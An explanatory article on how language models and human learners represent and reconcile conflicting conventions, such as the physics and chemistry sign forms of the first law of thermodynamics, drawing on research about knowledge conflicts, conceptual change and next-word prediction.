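# How Language Models Represent and Reconcile Conflicting Conventions for the Same Concept

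## What counts as a conflict between conventions?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns from a very large collection of books, articles, websites and computer code, and the people who wrote them often describe the same concept in different ways. Many of these differences are conventions, which are choices of definition, sign, unit, notation or scope that a community shares and that determine which answer is right within it. Other differences are mistakes. Whether a model handles conflicting descriptions well depends on which kind of difference is involved.

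The first law of thermodynamics, which applies the conservation of energy to heat and work, has two common forms. Suppose a gas absorbs 100 joules (J) of heat and does 40 J of work by pushing a piston outwards. Physicists usually write the change in the gas's internal energy as ΔU = Q − W, as OpenStax's textbook chapter *First Law of Thermodynamics* does. Q is the heat that enters the gas and W is the work the gas does, so W = +40 J. Chemists usually write ΔU = Q + W, as CSU East Bay's chemistry course does. There W is the work the surroundings do on the gas, so W = −40 J.

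| Equation | Meaning of W | Calculation | ΔU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, Q − W | work by the gas | 100 − 40 | 60 J |
| Chemistry, Q + W | work on the gas | 100 + (−40) | 60 J |
| Chemistry, Q + W | work by the gas (mixed) | 100 + 40 | 140 J |
| Physics, Q − W | work on the gas (mixed) | 100 − (−40) | 140 J |

Either convention gives the right answer if the reader uses it consistently. *Students’ interpretations of disciplinary convention with the first law of thermodynamics* (Parobek and Towns, 2023) quotes a chemistry student who mixed the two and then realized that "you can't mix and match".

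Nave, in *First Law of Thermodynamics*, calls the two forms the same law and attributes the difference to what each field studies. Physicists tend to think of a gas that drives an engine, while chemists more often deal with processes in which the surroundings do work on the system. IU Pressbooks' *The First Law of Thermodynamics* gives a similar history and recommends writing "in" and "out" beside the symbols so that readers don't have to guess the author's field. The field doesn't always determine the form, though. BoxSand, the website of a physics course at Oregon State University, warns that the OpenStax textbook and the class use forms that differ by a minus sign.

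### Five cases

The two forms of the first law describe the same behavior of the gas, because changing the sign of W turns every true statement in one notation into a true statement in the other. Units work the same way, and so does the choice of whether to count 0 as a natural number, since mathematicians who start at 0 and those who start at 1 can restate each other's theorems without loss. An unusual example is the teaching system in *A Pedagogical MKS-based Electromagnetic Unit Convention with ε0=μ0=1/c* (Sanetullaev, 2026), which gives the electric and magnetic constants of empty space, ε₀ and μ₀, the same value, 1/c, where c is the speed of light. Their product is still 1/c², as in the standard system, and a fixed factor of about 19.41 converts charges and currents between the two systems. One student objected that the constants are two different things with different values, and asked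 how they could now be equal. They are equal because of the choice of units, which doesn't change anything about empty space.

Sometimes one notation has two meanings, and the reader must work out which applies. In *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark for formal mathematical reasoning, the symbol |x| can mean the absolute value of a number or the size of a set. The software assigns no meaning to the symbol until the surrounding text shows whether x is a number or a set, and then replaces it with Abs(x) or Card(x).

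A simplified and an advanced account of a concept do not translate into each other so cleanly. The simplified account is a description or theory that teachers present first as an approximation, and the advanced account later refines or replaces it. In the Bohr model, a simplified account that many schools teach, the electron of a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus at a fixed distance. Quantum mechanics replaces that orbit with a spread of probabilities for the electron's position. Both accounts give −13.6 electronvolts for the atom's lowest energy. But the Bohr model gives the electron one unit of orbital angular momentum in that state, while quantum mechanics gives it none, and experiments support quantum mechanics. Changing a sign or unit does not remove this difference. The Bohr model is an approximation with a limited range, and it already fails for helium, the next element.

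Other answers hold only for a place, a year or a software version. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of research on conflicting information, gives the example of who runs Amazon Web Services. The answer has been Matt Garman since June 2024, but older text names Andy Jassy. Another of its examples is which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first, which depends on the country. Similarly, in the programming language Python, 3/2 equals 1 in version 2 and 1.5 in version 3. In these cases the facts themselves vary, and the speaker has not said which place, year or version they mean.

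The parties to a contract can redefine a term for that contract alone, even if no one else uses it that way. Suppose they agree that "business day" includes Saturday, and a supplier who receives an order on Friday has two business days to deliver. The deadline is then Monday, rather than Tuesday as it would be under the ordinary meaning.

The remaining case is a plain contradiction, in which at least one side is false. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, found web pages that gave either April 4 or May 30, 2017 as the start of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. The season began on April 4 and ended on May 30, which probably explains the mistake but does not make the later date a convention. Contradictions are common too. Liu and Roth report an earlier finding that Google searches returned conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous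 factual questions.

### Truth under a convention

In all of these cases except the plain contradiction, a sentence is true or false only under a given convention. Write v(s, c, w) for the truth value of a sentence s under a convention c when the world is in state w. For the expanding gas, "W is positive" is true under the physics convention and false under the chemistry convention, though w is the same. For the head of Amazon Web Services, c has to include the date the question is about. In a plain contradiction, two writers share c and w, but one asserts s and the other denies it.

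The Bohr atom fits this scheme least well, because physicists are right that electrons do not travel in fixed orbits, whatever a school syllabus teaches. The convention determines which answer suits a question posed within the simplified account, and how much accuracy the questioner wants.

Bergstra and Tucker (2026), in *On Ambiguity*, describe a method that helps to tell the cases apart. They replace an ambiguous word with a new word for each meaning, then check whether the disagreement remains. Their example is "fraction". The expression 4/6 has an even denominator, but it is odd to say this of the number 4/6, which is also 2/3. Using separate words for the expression and its value removes the disagreement. Replacing W with "work by the gas" and "work on the gas" likewise settles the disagreement over signs, but the method does not resolve the *Prison Break* case. Bergstra and Tucker also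 call a term "rigidly ambiguous" when each community gives it one clear meaning but the meanings differ between communities. Perhaps authors so often leave a convention unstated because their usual readers see nothing to clarify.

Treating every conflict as an error would mark valid thermodynamics textbooks as wrong, while treating every conflict as a difference of perspective would accept wrong answers such as May 30. Cattan and colleagues measured how common different types of conflict are in search results. They took 458 questions, retrieved about nine web pages for each, and had trained annotators label the type of conflict. They found no conflict for 161 questions. Of the other 297, 115 had different but compatible answers, 115 had opposing opinions or research results, 62 had outdated information, and only 5 had misinformation. Treating every conflict as an error would therefore have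 been wrong for 230 questions, and treating every conflict as a difference of perspective would have been wrong for 67. These shares do not describe the web as a whole, because the team drew its questions from collections that were likely to produce conflicts, and search engines rank unreliable pages lower. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reuses the same data but studies misinformation with planted falsehoods, because five real cases were too few.

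Cattan and colleagues also specify how a model should respond to each type. It should combine compatible answers, report a debate neutrally, prefer the recent figure to the outdated one and disregard misinformation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, similarly score conflicts by type. They count correct answers for misinformation, faulty inferences and changes over time. They measure how evenly the model draws on the texts when these differ in perspective or detail, or are about different people or things with the same name. Models often fail even when there is a single right answer. GPT-5 (2025) had the best accuracy of the seven models tested on changes over time (68.0%) and on misinformation (61.5%).

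### Inside a language model

A model handles text in small pieces, which are words or parts of words. Given the pieces x₁ to xₜ, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece,

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ),

selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. The symbol θ stands for the weights, which are billions of numbers inside the model. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the words that really came next in the training text receive higher probability. After training the weights normally stay fixed. The prompt is the text that a user or operator supplies on a given occasion.

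A model can therefore take its definition of W from its parametric knowledge or from the prompt. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes parametric knowledge as the knowledge that training embeds in the weights. A cue is anything in the prompt that indicates which convention applies, such as the word "chemistry", a date, a language, or a stated definition. A model's default convention is the one it uses without any explicit cue.

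A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called its activation, which a stack of layers updates in turn. In these layers, components called attention heads move information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. For example, to continue "In chemistry, the first law is ΔU = Q", the model has to produce a plus or a minus, and a head could bring forward the information that the sentence began with chemistry. *Task Matters* (2025) cites earlier work that found that some heads specialise in stored knowledge and others in the prompt.

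Researchers test such ideas with activation patching. They run the model on a chemistry prompt and save its activations, then run it on a matching physics prompt. During the second run, they replace one internal signal, such as the output of a single attention head, with its saved value from the chemistry run. If the model now writes a plus where it would have written a minus, that signal helped cause the choice of sign. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) names patching alongside the logit lens, a technique that converts the activation at a middle layer into the word the model would predict if it stopped there.

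A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. To build one, researchers give the model many statements they have labeled true or false and record an activation h for each. They then fit a and b so that a·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, which researchers can test with patching. Conflicting conventions make the labeling harder, because nobody can mark "W is positive when a gas expands" as true or false without first choosing between the physics and chemistry conventions.

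Yang and colleagues used a related classifier to test whether a model's activations show that texts in its prompt conflict. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, conflicting and consistent texts produced distinguishable activations, and different types of conflict became detectable at different layers. The pattern also held in GPT-OSS-20B.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Most research on models sorts conflicts by where the conflicting information is, and pays less attention to why it differs. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard division into three types, which *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights. In an inter-context conflict, two parts of the prompt disagree, as when a search returns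 pages that contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model has stored conflicting answers in its weights and gives one or the other depending on how the user phrases the question.

The term "context-memory conflict" fits the Amazon Web Services example, where the model's weights hold the name of the former head and a retrieved page names the current one. It fits the contract poorly, because counting Saturday as a business day involves neither of the two main causes that Xu and colleagues identify for this type of conflict, outdated stored knowledge and misinformation in the prompt. The ordinary meaning of "business day" remains correct everywhere else, so the model only has to apply the contract's definition while the contract is under discussion.

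Exact notation fits awkwardly into inter-context conflict, because any method that compares formulas will classify two textbook pages with opposite signs as contradictory even though both are right. The finer categories help only partly. Cattan and colleagues test whether one person could agree with both answers, so they would presumably class the pages as compatible. But they advise consolidating compatible answers, and carelessly merging these two gives 140 J. None of the categories fits the Bohr atom well either. Yang and colleagues have a category for answers that differ in detail, such as a diagnosis that names a syndrome and one that names the germ behind it. Those two diagnoses can both be correct, whereas the Bohr atom and quantum mechanics give different values for the same angular momentum.

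The concept of intra-memory conflict fits poorly with answers that depend on time or place, and with any pair of conventions that a model has learned properly. Its definition assumes that the differently phrased questions have the same intent. If one phrasing mentions chemistry and the other physics, the intent has changed and the sign should change too. Augenstein's group built a dataset of static facts, facts that change over time and disputed facts, and expected the last two to produce intra-memory conflict. To detect it, they used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. But a question without a date can draw varied answers both from a model that has correctly learned the whole succession of chief executives and from one that has confused them. Adding the year would separate the two models, because only the first would then consistently give the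 right name.

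## How do students hold a simplified and an advanced account of one concept?

People also learn conflicting descriptions of one concept, usually years apart. A student may be taught at school that electrons orbit the nucleus, and at university that they do not. Psychologists and education researchers have long disagreed about what happens to the earlier account once a student learns the later one.

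On the replacement view, learning the new account rebuilds the concept and the old account disappears. On the coexistence view, the student keeps both, and they compete whenever a question involves both. Supporters of the pieces view doubt that students started with a whole account. They think knowledge consists of many small ideas, and that the details of a question determine which ones come to mind.

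The earlier account may be an intuition that children form before any teaching, such as the idea that air is empty space, or a simplified account that a teacher presented, such as the Bohr atom. Most experiments that time people's answers concern intuitions, so their results may not apply to simplified accounts.

### Do old ideas disappear?

The replacement view fits what people say when they aren't rushed. Young children deny that plants are alive but typically change their minds by age eight or nine, and most adults say that the earth orbits the sun. The view can also allow for a period of overlap. The philosopher Thagard, whose work Taber (2000) discusses in *Multiple frameworks?*, argues that people build and explore a new theory while still holding the old one. They use the new theory more as its advantages become clear, and the old one falls into disuse. On this reading, students who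 give mixed answers are partway through the change.

If the old idea has really gone, it should no longer slow anyone down. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested this with 65 undergraduates, who judged 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, including fractions, astronomy and evolution. Intuition and science agree about half of the statements and disagree about the other half, as in these four about matter:

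| Statement | Intuition | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks are composed of matter | true | true |
| Numbers are composed of matter | false | false |
| Fire is composed of matter | true | false |
| Air is composed of matter | false | true |

Both halves use the same sentence patterns and have equal numbers of true and false statements, so neither complicated wording nor a habit of answering "true" can easily explain a difference between them.

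In all ten subjects, students were less accurate where science contradicts intuition. They correctly judged 90% of the statements about matter that agree with intuition, but only 61% of those that conflict with it. They were also slower in all ten subjects, and the delay was statistically significant in eight. For fractions, the average response time rose from 3.5 to 4.1 seconds. The better-known journal version, Shtulman and Valcarcel's *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), found the same pattern. According to Scientific American, it tested 150 students, again with 200 statements.

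The delays in the 2011 data have more than one possible cause. Students got only 47% of the conflicting statements right in evolution and 50% in mechanics, which is no better than guessing. Many of them had probably never learned the science properly, and people who are unsure also answer slowly. When Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, the delay was significant in nine subject areas, but some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

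They also expected more interference from ideas that people give up late, such as those about mechanics, than from ideas they give up in childhood. The accuracy figures fit this, with an average gap of 23 percentage points for the late subjects and 19 for the early ones. The times are less clear, because the paper's text gives a longer delay for the late subjects, 507 milliseconds (ms) against 375, but the times it lists for individual subjects average out to a delay of only about 300 ms.

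### Can context or teaching remove the conflict?

Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, chose life and matter, two topics that most undergraduates have learned well. They reasoned that a hint or a lesson should make people both faster and more accurate if it leads them directly to the scientific answer, but more accurate and no faster if the intuitive answer still comes to mind and they have to overrule it.

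In the first experiment, 100 students judged 480 statements each. Between statements, 34 saw scientific images, 32 saw everyday images and 34 saw only a cross. For statements about weight, the scientific images were force diagrams and the everyday images showed objects such as dumbbells and scales. The odds of a correct answer were about one and a half times as high with scientific images as with everyday images or the cross. But the scientific images did not make correct answers faster. Correct answers took 1,064 ms on average for conflicting statements and 940 ms for agreeing ones.

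Accuracy was about the same with everyday images as with the cross, which suggests that students were already starting from the intuitive reading. Whether the scientific images worked by bringing the right idea to mind is less certain. Their benefit was not reliably larger for conflicting statements than for agreeing ones, so they may just have made students more careful. Shtulman and Young consider this possibility and think it less likely, partly because the everyday images did not lower accuracy.

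The second experiment gives better evidence. Another 138 students judged 240 statements, took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, and judged 240 more. The tutorial explained the science and corrected common mistakes. Students who studied life, for example, learned that algae are alive although they do not appear to move on their own, and that comets are not alive although they appear to move on their own. The topic a student did not study served as the control.

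Students' accuracy on conflicting statements rose from 81% to 92% in the topic they had studied in a tutorial. The accuracy gap between conflicting and agreeing statements shrank from 10 points to 4 in that topic, but did not shrink in the other. The extra time students took on conflicting statements fell from 138 to 101 ms, but it fell as much in the topic without a tutorial, so practice with the task probably explains the change. In an earlier experiment, elementary-school children's accuracy on conflicting statements also rose after a lesson, from 65% to 75%, with no gain in speed.

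Seven minutes of teaching could hardly erase an idea held since childhood, so evidence from experts matters. Science professors are also slower and less accurate on conflicting statements, though they do better than non-scientists. Biology professors at Yale took longer to classify plants as living than to classify animals as living. Shtulman and Young caution, however, that a biologist who works on reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else.

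Other evidence comes from the brain. People who correctly answer that a large and a small object fall at the same rate show more activity in regions associated with detecting errors and holding back responses. Alzheimer's disease weakens this kind of control, and patients often accept explanations that healthy adults reject, even with plenty of time to answer. One such explanation is that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink.

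These results make complete replacement unlikely, at least for intuitions. They are weaker evidence that people keep a whole second theory. A single association between movement and life would be enough to slow a biologist classifying a tree, and the pieces view also predicts that slowing.

### Small ideas and the wording of questions

diSessa (2002) criticizes much research on conceptual change for picturing it as a path from naive concept A to expert concept B. In diSessa's alternative, people explain physical events with "phenomenological primitives", which are simple ideas that seem to need no further explanation. One is that constant effort is needed to keep something moving. Bao and Redish, in *Model Analysis*, separate this into a general idea, that a continued effect needs a continued cause, and its application to motion.

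The general idea is often right. A room stays warm in winter only while the heating is on, and a heavy box slides across a carpet only while someone pushes it. But the idea gives wrong answers about a ball in flight or a spacecraft. On the pieces view, a physics student can therefore keep the idea but has to learn where it applies.

The best evidence for this view is that small changes in a question can change students' answers. Bao and Redish describe an experiment in which Steinberg and Sabella gave engineering students two questions about an object moving vertically at constant speed, so that the upward and downward forces were equal. One question used physics-laboratory language to describe a metal sphere on a platform being lowered, and 90% of the students answered it correctly. The other used everyday language to describe an elevator going up on a cable, and only 54% answered it correctly.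 Another 36% said that the upward force was greater, as the intuition about motion and effort would suggest. Sabella later found that the direction of motion made little difference.

A student with one consistent theory, right or wrong, should have treated the two questions alike. The coexistence view can explain the result if laboratory language prompts one theory and everyday language the other. To choose between the two views, researchers need to know whether each of a student's explanations is stable and covers many cases or appears only for particular questions.

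### Accounts that students learned in class

Taber looked for this kind of stability in one student, Tajinder, who was taking a two-year chemistry course at an English college. Taber interviewed him 23 times and, as Taber reports in *Educational Research Methods*, also collected 15 pieces of his coursework. Tajinder explained chemical bonds in three ways:

- atoms bond in order to get a full outer shell of electrons;
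- atoms bond because the result has lower energy;
- atoms bond because positive and negative charges attract.

Tajinder arrived with the explanation about full shells and added the other two during the course. He kept applying the first one to bonds in many substances over seventeen months, but relied on it less as time went on. In an interview near the middle of his second year, he used all three explanations for the bond in an oxygen molecule. When Taber pointed this out, Tajinder replied, "I don't think any single one is totally correct", and said that his choice depended on the situation.

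A chemist would not treat these as three independent explanations, because electrical attraction accounts for the lower energy and the rule about full shells is a useful shortcut that fails in many cases. Tajinder even talked about hydrogen "having a full octet", which means eight outer electrons, although a hydrogen atom's shell holds only two. But he used each explanation for months and applied it to many substances, so he was not making them up for the interviewer. His case is good evidence that such explanations can coexist, but little evidence of how common this is, because he was more confident and articulate than most students, and Taber accepts that other students' knowledge may well be fragmentary.

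All three explanations came from chemistry lessons, so the case is closer to the Bohr atom than the timing experiments are. Chemists keep several definitions of some terms. Oxidation can mean gaining oxygen, losing electrons or increasing in oxidation number, which chemists assign by a set of rules. Taber asks why students should not treat explanations of bonding the same way, choosing whichever one suits the task.

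*Modeling and Representing Conceptual Change in the Learning of Successive Theories* (Zuccarini and Malgieri, 2021) discusses what happens when the earlier account is itself a scientific theory. Unlike intuitions, such a theory comes with equations, diagrams and standard problems, and students can usually name it and talk about it. Some taught theories also have a clear limit. Newton's mechanics works well when speeds are small compared with the speed of light, so a student can use the speed to decide whether to apply relativity. The boundary between classical and quantum physics is much harder to state. Zuccarini and Malgieri say there is little research on how well students understand an older theory and how this affects their learning of its successor.

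It seems plausible that a clear boundary makes two accounts easier to keep apart, but the timing experiments do not test this. The fractions in Shtulman and Valcarcel's 2011 test are perhaps the closest case. The intuition that 1/17 is greater than 1/9 comes from experience with whole numbers, and children get some of that experience at school. Fractions also produced the longest delay of the ten subject areas.

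### Classical and quantum views of an electron

Baily and Finkelstein (2009), in *Development of quantum perspectives in modern physics*, studied University of Colorado students who had learned classical physics and were finishing a first course in quantum physics. Classical courses encourage what the researchers call a realist view, in which an object always has a definite position, whether or not anyone knows it. They contrast this with a quantum view, in which an electron spreads out like a wave until it meets a detector.

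Baily and Finkelstein asked students about three topics. The first was the double-slit experiment, in which electrons pass one at a time through a barrier with two openings and gradually build up a striped pattern typical of waves. The second was a comparison between a quantum measurement and a marble falling through rows of pegs. The third was a statement that the electron in an atom is always at a definite place, even though nobody knows where. Of the 77 students who answered all three, 17% took the quantum view throughout, 22% took the realist view throughout, and the other 61% gave mixed answers. Baily and Finkelstein conclude that students can hold both views without always knowing when to use each.

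The 61% figure doesn't quite support that conclusion. If students had tossed a coin for each answer, about 75% would have given mixed answers, so a count over three questions cannot distinguish students who switch between two views from students who are guessing. Comparing two classes is more informative. One instructor explicitly taught that each electron goes through both slits, and 78% of that class gave a quantum answer about the slits. The other instructor mostly avoided the issue, and 11% of that class gave a quantum answer while 75% gave a realist one.

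The difference was much smaller for the electron in an atom, where 44% of the first class and 23% of the second rejected a definite position. Explicit teaching affected the answers, but mainly for the experiment the instructor had discussed. Across the two classes, a third of the students who took the quantum view of the slits still agreed that an electron in an atom has a definite position.

Students can start with a simplified account of a concept even when they know it is inaccurate and can give a better one. In a follow-up study, *Ontological Flexibility and the Learning of Quantum Mechanics*, Baily and Finkelstein (2014) interviewed 19 students during or just after a quantum physics course and began by asking them to describe an electron. Most started with something like a planet in orbit. When the interviewer asked, every student said they knew that the Bohr atom is inaccurate, and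 most went on to describe a cloud of probability.

### When students merge two accounts

Some students combined the two accounts instead of switching between them. Three of the 19 fairly consistently described an electron as a particle and a wave at the same time. One compared the electron to a train whose possible tracks go through both slits and interfere with each other, though the train travels along just one. None of the instructors had taught this view, which closely resembles pilot-wave theory, a minority interpretation of quantum mechanics in which a wave guides a particle along a definite path.

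A merged account isn't necessarily a mistake. Physicists disagree about what an electron does between the slits and the screen, and a student can arrive at a defensible position without knowing that anyone else holds it. But a student who mixes the two sign conventions for the first law of thermodynamics gets an energy that is wrong under any interpretation of physics.

In other cases students reach a right answer by reasoning that neither account supports. For *Classical-ish* (2015), Dreyfus, Sohr and colleagues filmed five physics majors discussing a worksheet question about why quantum mechanics does not allow a particle trapped in a box to have zero energy. One student, Bob, argued that a particle with no energy would be at rest at a definite place, and so would have both a definite position and a definite momentum, which quantum mechanics forbids. His conclusion and last step are correct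 quantum physics, but the idea that a particle with zero momentum must be at a definite place is classical.

The same group later discussed whether the particle slows down near the walls, moving their pencils back and forth as if the particle were a ball. Bob noticed and said, "Now we sound like we're switching from quantum to classical explanations." The group then discussed whether the classical picture was safe here and decided to call the particle "classical-ish". Dreyfus and colleagues regard this kind of checking as part of becoming an expert. The students did it unprompted, though five volunteers in an advanced course may not be typical.

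Teachers also need a standard for judging a merged account, which is hard to find in some subjects. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (Genz, 2025) presents a multiple-choice test on the physics of flight. Genz notes that exact solutions to the equations of air flow are unavailable for a wide range of cases, so there is no neutral reference for judging how accurate different explanations are. The test therefore covers only ideas basic and well established enough for teachers to score an answer as expert or naive.

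Some researchers, including Slotta and Chi, whose work Baily and Finkelstein discuss, think teachers should avoid misleading pictures, such as electric current as water in a pipe, from the start. Baily and Finkelstein prefer to teach several pictures along with the limits of each. Their evidence supports this approach for electrons, because physicists don't agree on a single picture that teachers could use instead.

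### How can researchers measure the mixture?

A class may get half the answers right on a test about force and motion because half of the students understand the subject and the other half do not, or because every student is right half of the time. A teacher would want to respond differently to these two cases, and Bao and Redish devised a measure that distinguishes them.

Researchers first interview students to find the accounts they commonly use, which for force and motion are Newton's and an intuitive one. In Newton's account, an object can keep moving without any force in the direction of its motion, while in the intuitive account such a force always acts on a moving object. The researchers then match each answer on a multiple-choice test to an account. One question asks which forces act on a steel ball after a boy has thrown it straight up, ignoring air resistance. "Gravity only" counts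 as Newtonian, and any answer that includes a fading upward force counts as intuitive. Answers that fit neither account go into a third category.

For each student, let q₁ be the share of questions that the student answers with the Newtonian account and q₂ the share with the intuitive one. If every answer fits one of the two, then q₁ + q₂ = 1. The student's vector contains the square roots of these shares:

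u = (√q₁, √q₂)

The next step is to multiply each entry of this vector by each entry, which gives a two-by-two matrix:

| | Newtonian | Intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Newtonian** | q₁ | √(q₁q₂) |
| **Intuitive** | √(q₁q₂) | q₂ |

If a student uses the Newtonian account on four questions out of five, the diagonal entries, from top left to bottom right, are the shares 0.8 and 0.2, and the other two entries are each √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. For a student who uses only one account, one share is zero, so the off-diagonal entries are zero too.

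The class matrix is the average of all the students' matrices. In a divided class, half of the students always use the Newtonian account and half always use the intuitive one. Each Newtonian student's matrix has a 1 at the top left, each of the others has a 1 at the bottom right, and all the remaining entries are 0. In a mixed class, every student uses each account half of the time, so each student's vector is (√0.5, √0.5) and all four entries of the student's matrix are 0.5.

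| Entry of the class matrix | Divided class | Mixed class |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian × Newtonian | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intuitive × intuitive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Newtonian × intuitive (both entries) | 0 | 0.5 |

The diagonal gives the share of all answers that used each account, so it is the same for both classes. Their average scores are also the same. Only the off-diagonal entries show whether individual students mix the accounts. Bao and Redish use square roots so that the diagonal entries equal the shares. If they had multiplied the shares themselves, every entry for an evenly split student would be 0.25, and the diagonal would add up to 0.5 instead of 1.

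They applied the measure to five questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used physics test, answered by 778 students in 14 classes at the University of Maryland. All the classes had ordinary lectures. Half also had tutorials, in which small groups of students worked through guided worksheets, while the other half had traditional problem-solving sessions.

| Class type | Newtonian share | Intuitive share | Off-diagonal entry |
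|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, before | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Traditional, after | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Tutorial, before | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Tutorial, after | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Bao and Redish conclude that after traditional teaching a typical student used each account about half the time, and that most students in the tutorial classes used the Newtonian account fairly consistently. They base this on the matrix's main eigenvector, which is roughly the vector that best matches the students' vectors. But when a class's answers divide evenly between two accounts, this vector gives both accounts equal weight if some students mix them, even if most students are not evenly split.

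The off-diagonal entries support a more modest conclusion, that between half and two-thirds of the students in the traditional classes mixed the two accounts and the rest used only one, leaving aside the few answers that fit neither. The average for these classes was 0.25. On five questions, a student who uses both accounts contributes 0.40 to the average if their answers split four to one, and 0.49 if they split three to two. The same calculation gives roughly 55% to 70% for the tutorial classes. The tutorials more than doubled the use of Newton's account but do not seem to have made individual students more consistent. Shtulman and Young's tutorials likewise made students more accurate without removing the delay.

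The result also depends on the questions. Suppose a student always uses Newton's account for laboratory equipment and the intuitive account for elevators. This student would seem to rely on Newton's account if most questions were about laboratory equipment, and on the intuitive account if most were about elevators. Bao and Redish therefore treat the vector as a description of a student and a test together. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the student would have the same vector as someone who picks an account at random, though only the first student's answers are predictable. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one detail of a question at a time and see whether the answer changes. Researchers need the same method to test a language model that has learned from both school and advanced textbooks.

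## What does a model learn from training text that contradicts itself?

A language model may be trained on two textbooks that use opposite signs for the same quantity. Unlike a student, it can't ask a teacher which sign to use. Training adjusts its weights to fit passages from each book in turn. Whether the model ends up with one convention, both or a muddle depends on what this procedure rewards.

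### What does next-word prediction reward?

For each word of training text, the model incurs a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to that word. Suppose that 70% of the texts that state the first law of thermodynamics use convention A, the physicists' ΔU = Q − W, and 30% use convention B, the chemists' ΔU = Q + W. (These figures are invented.) If nothing before the sign reveals the field, and the model gives the minus sign a probability of p, its average penalty is

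−0.7 log₂ p − 0.3 log₂(1 − p).

This average loss is smallest when p = 0.7, where it equals 0.88 bits. A model that gave the minus sign a probability of 99% would have an average loss of 2.0 bits, because its loss would be high on every chemistry text. Training therefore pushes the model to match the frequencies of the two conventions rather than predict only the more common one.

The model can do better still if earlier words carry information about the field. Suppose the word "reaction" comes before the sign in 90% of the chemistry texts and 10% of the physics texts. A model that uses this cue can reduce its average penalty to 0.43 bits, about half. To do so, it has to learn both conventions and which kind of text each belongs to. In general, the best prediction is

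P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(convention | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, convention),

where the sum runs over the conventions. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a formula of this kind for the hidden "concepts" behind documents, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the two factors as inferring the hidden variable and then conditioning on it.

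Bayes' rule gives the first factor. Before the cue, the odds of B against A are 30 to 70. The cue is nine times as likely in B texts, so the odds become 270 to 70. The probability of B rises from 0.30 to 270/340, or about 0.79. If each field always uses its own sign, the model should now give the plus sign that same probability. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise it to about 0.97. Real cues overlap, though. A text that contains "reaction" is also likely to contain "enthalpy", so the second word adds less than the first.

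Xie and colleagues proved that a model will select the right concept as a prompt supplies more examples, but their proof assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that a simple random process produced that text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the same reasoning on ordinary models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no questions answered in character, for instance as a narcissist, and measured how likely the model became to give the next answer in character. Their formula adds the evidence from the examples to the initial odds, both expressed as logarithms. After they fitted its constants, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers on data not used in the fitting. Ten examples provided less than ten times as much evidence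 as one.

The mixture formula has no term for truth, so a model gains from learning whether statements are true only if this helps it predict words. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way it can help. They trained a very small model on text that grouped true statements with true ones and false statements with false ones. The model learned to separate true from false because knowing whether one statement was true helped it predict the next.

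### Why can a solution change convention partway?

The formula gives probabilities for the next word, but it does not make the model choose a convention and keep to it. Suppose a prompt describes a reaction in which a gas absorbs 100 J of heat and does 40 J of work by expanding, and the model gives the chemistry convention a probability of 0.79, as above. It then writes "W = 40 J", which is correct here only under the physics convention. But chemists also write "W = 40 J" when the surroundings compress a gas, so a model that responds to this expression alone might treat it as only three times as likely in physics texts. The odds of chemistry against physics then fall from 27:7 to 9:7, which gives chemistry a probability of 0.56. The model is still more likely to write ΔU = Q + W, which leads to 140 J, a wrong answer in both fields. A better predictor would combine "W = 40 J" with the fact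 that the gas is expanding, and would give the physics convention a probability close to 1.

*Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) describes similar failures in research physics. Models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous expression without justifying it, where a physicist would ask which is meant. If they lose track of a change of variables, they may "correct" valid notation or apply an operation that was valid only before the change, and the error carries into later steps.

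Each word a model writes becomes part of the text it predicts from, so its earlier lines act as cues for later ones. This usually helps. Once a solution contains the full equation ΔU = Q − W, the rest of it is much more likely to follow the physics convention. But an early mistake can also carry forward. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth step. This effect persisted in larger models, but not in models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

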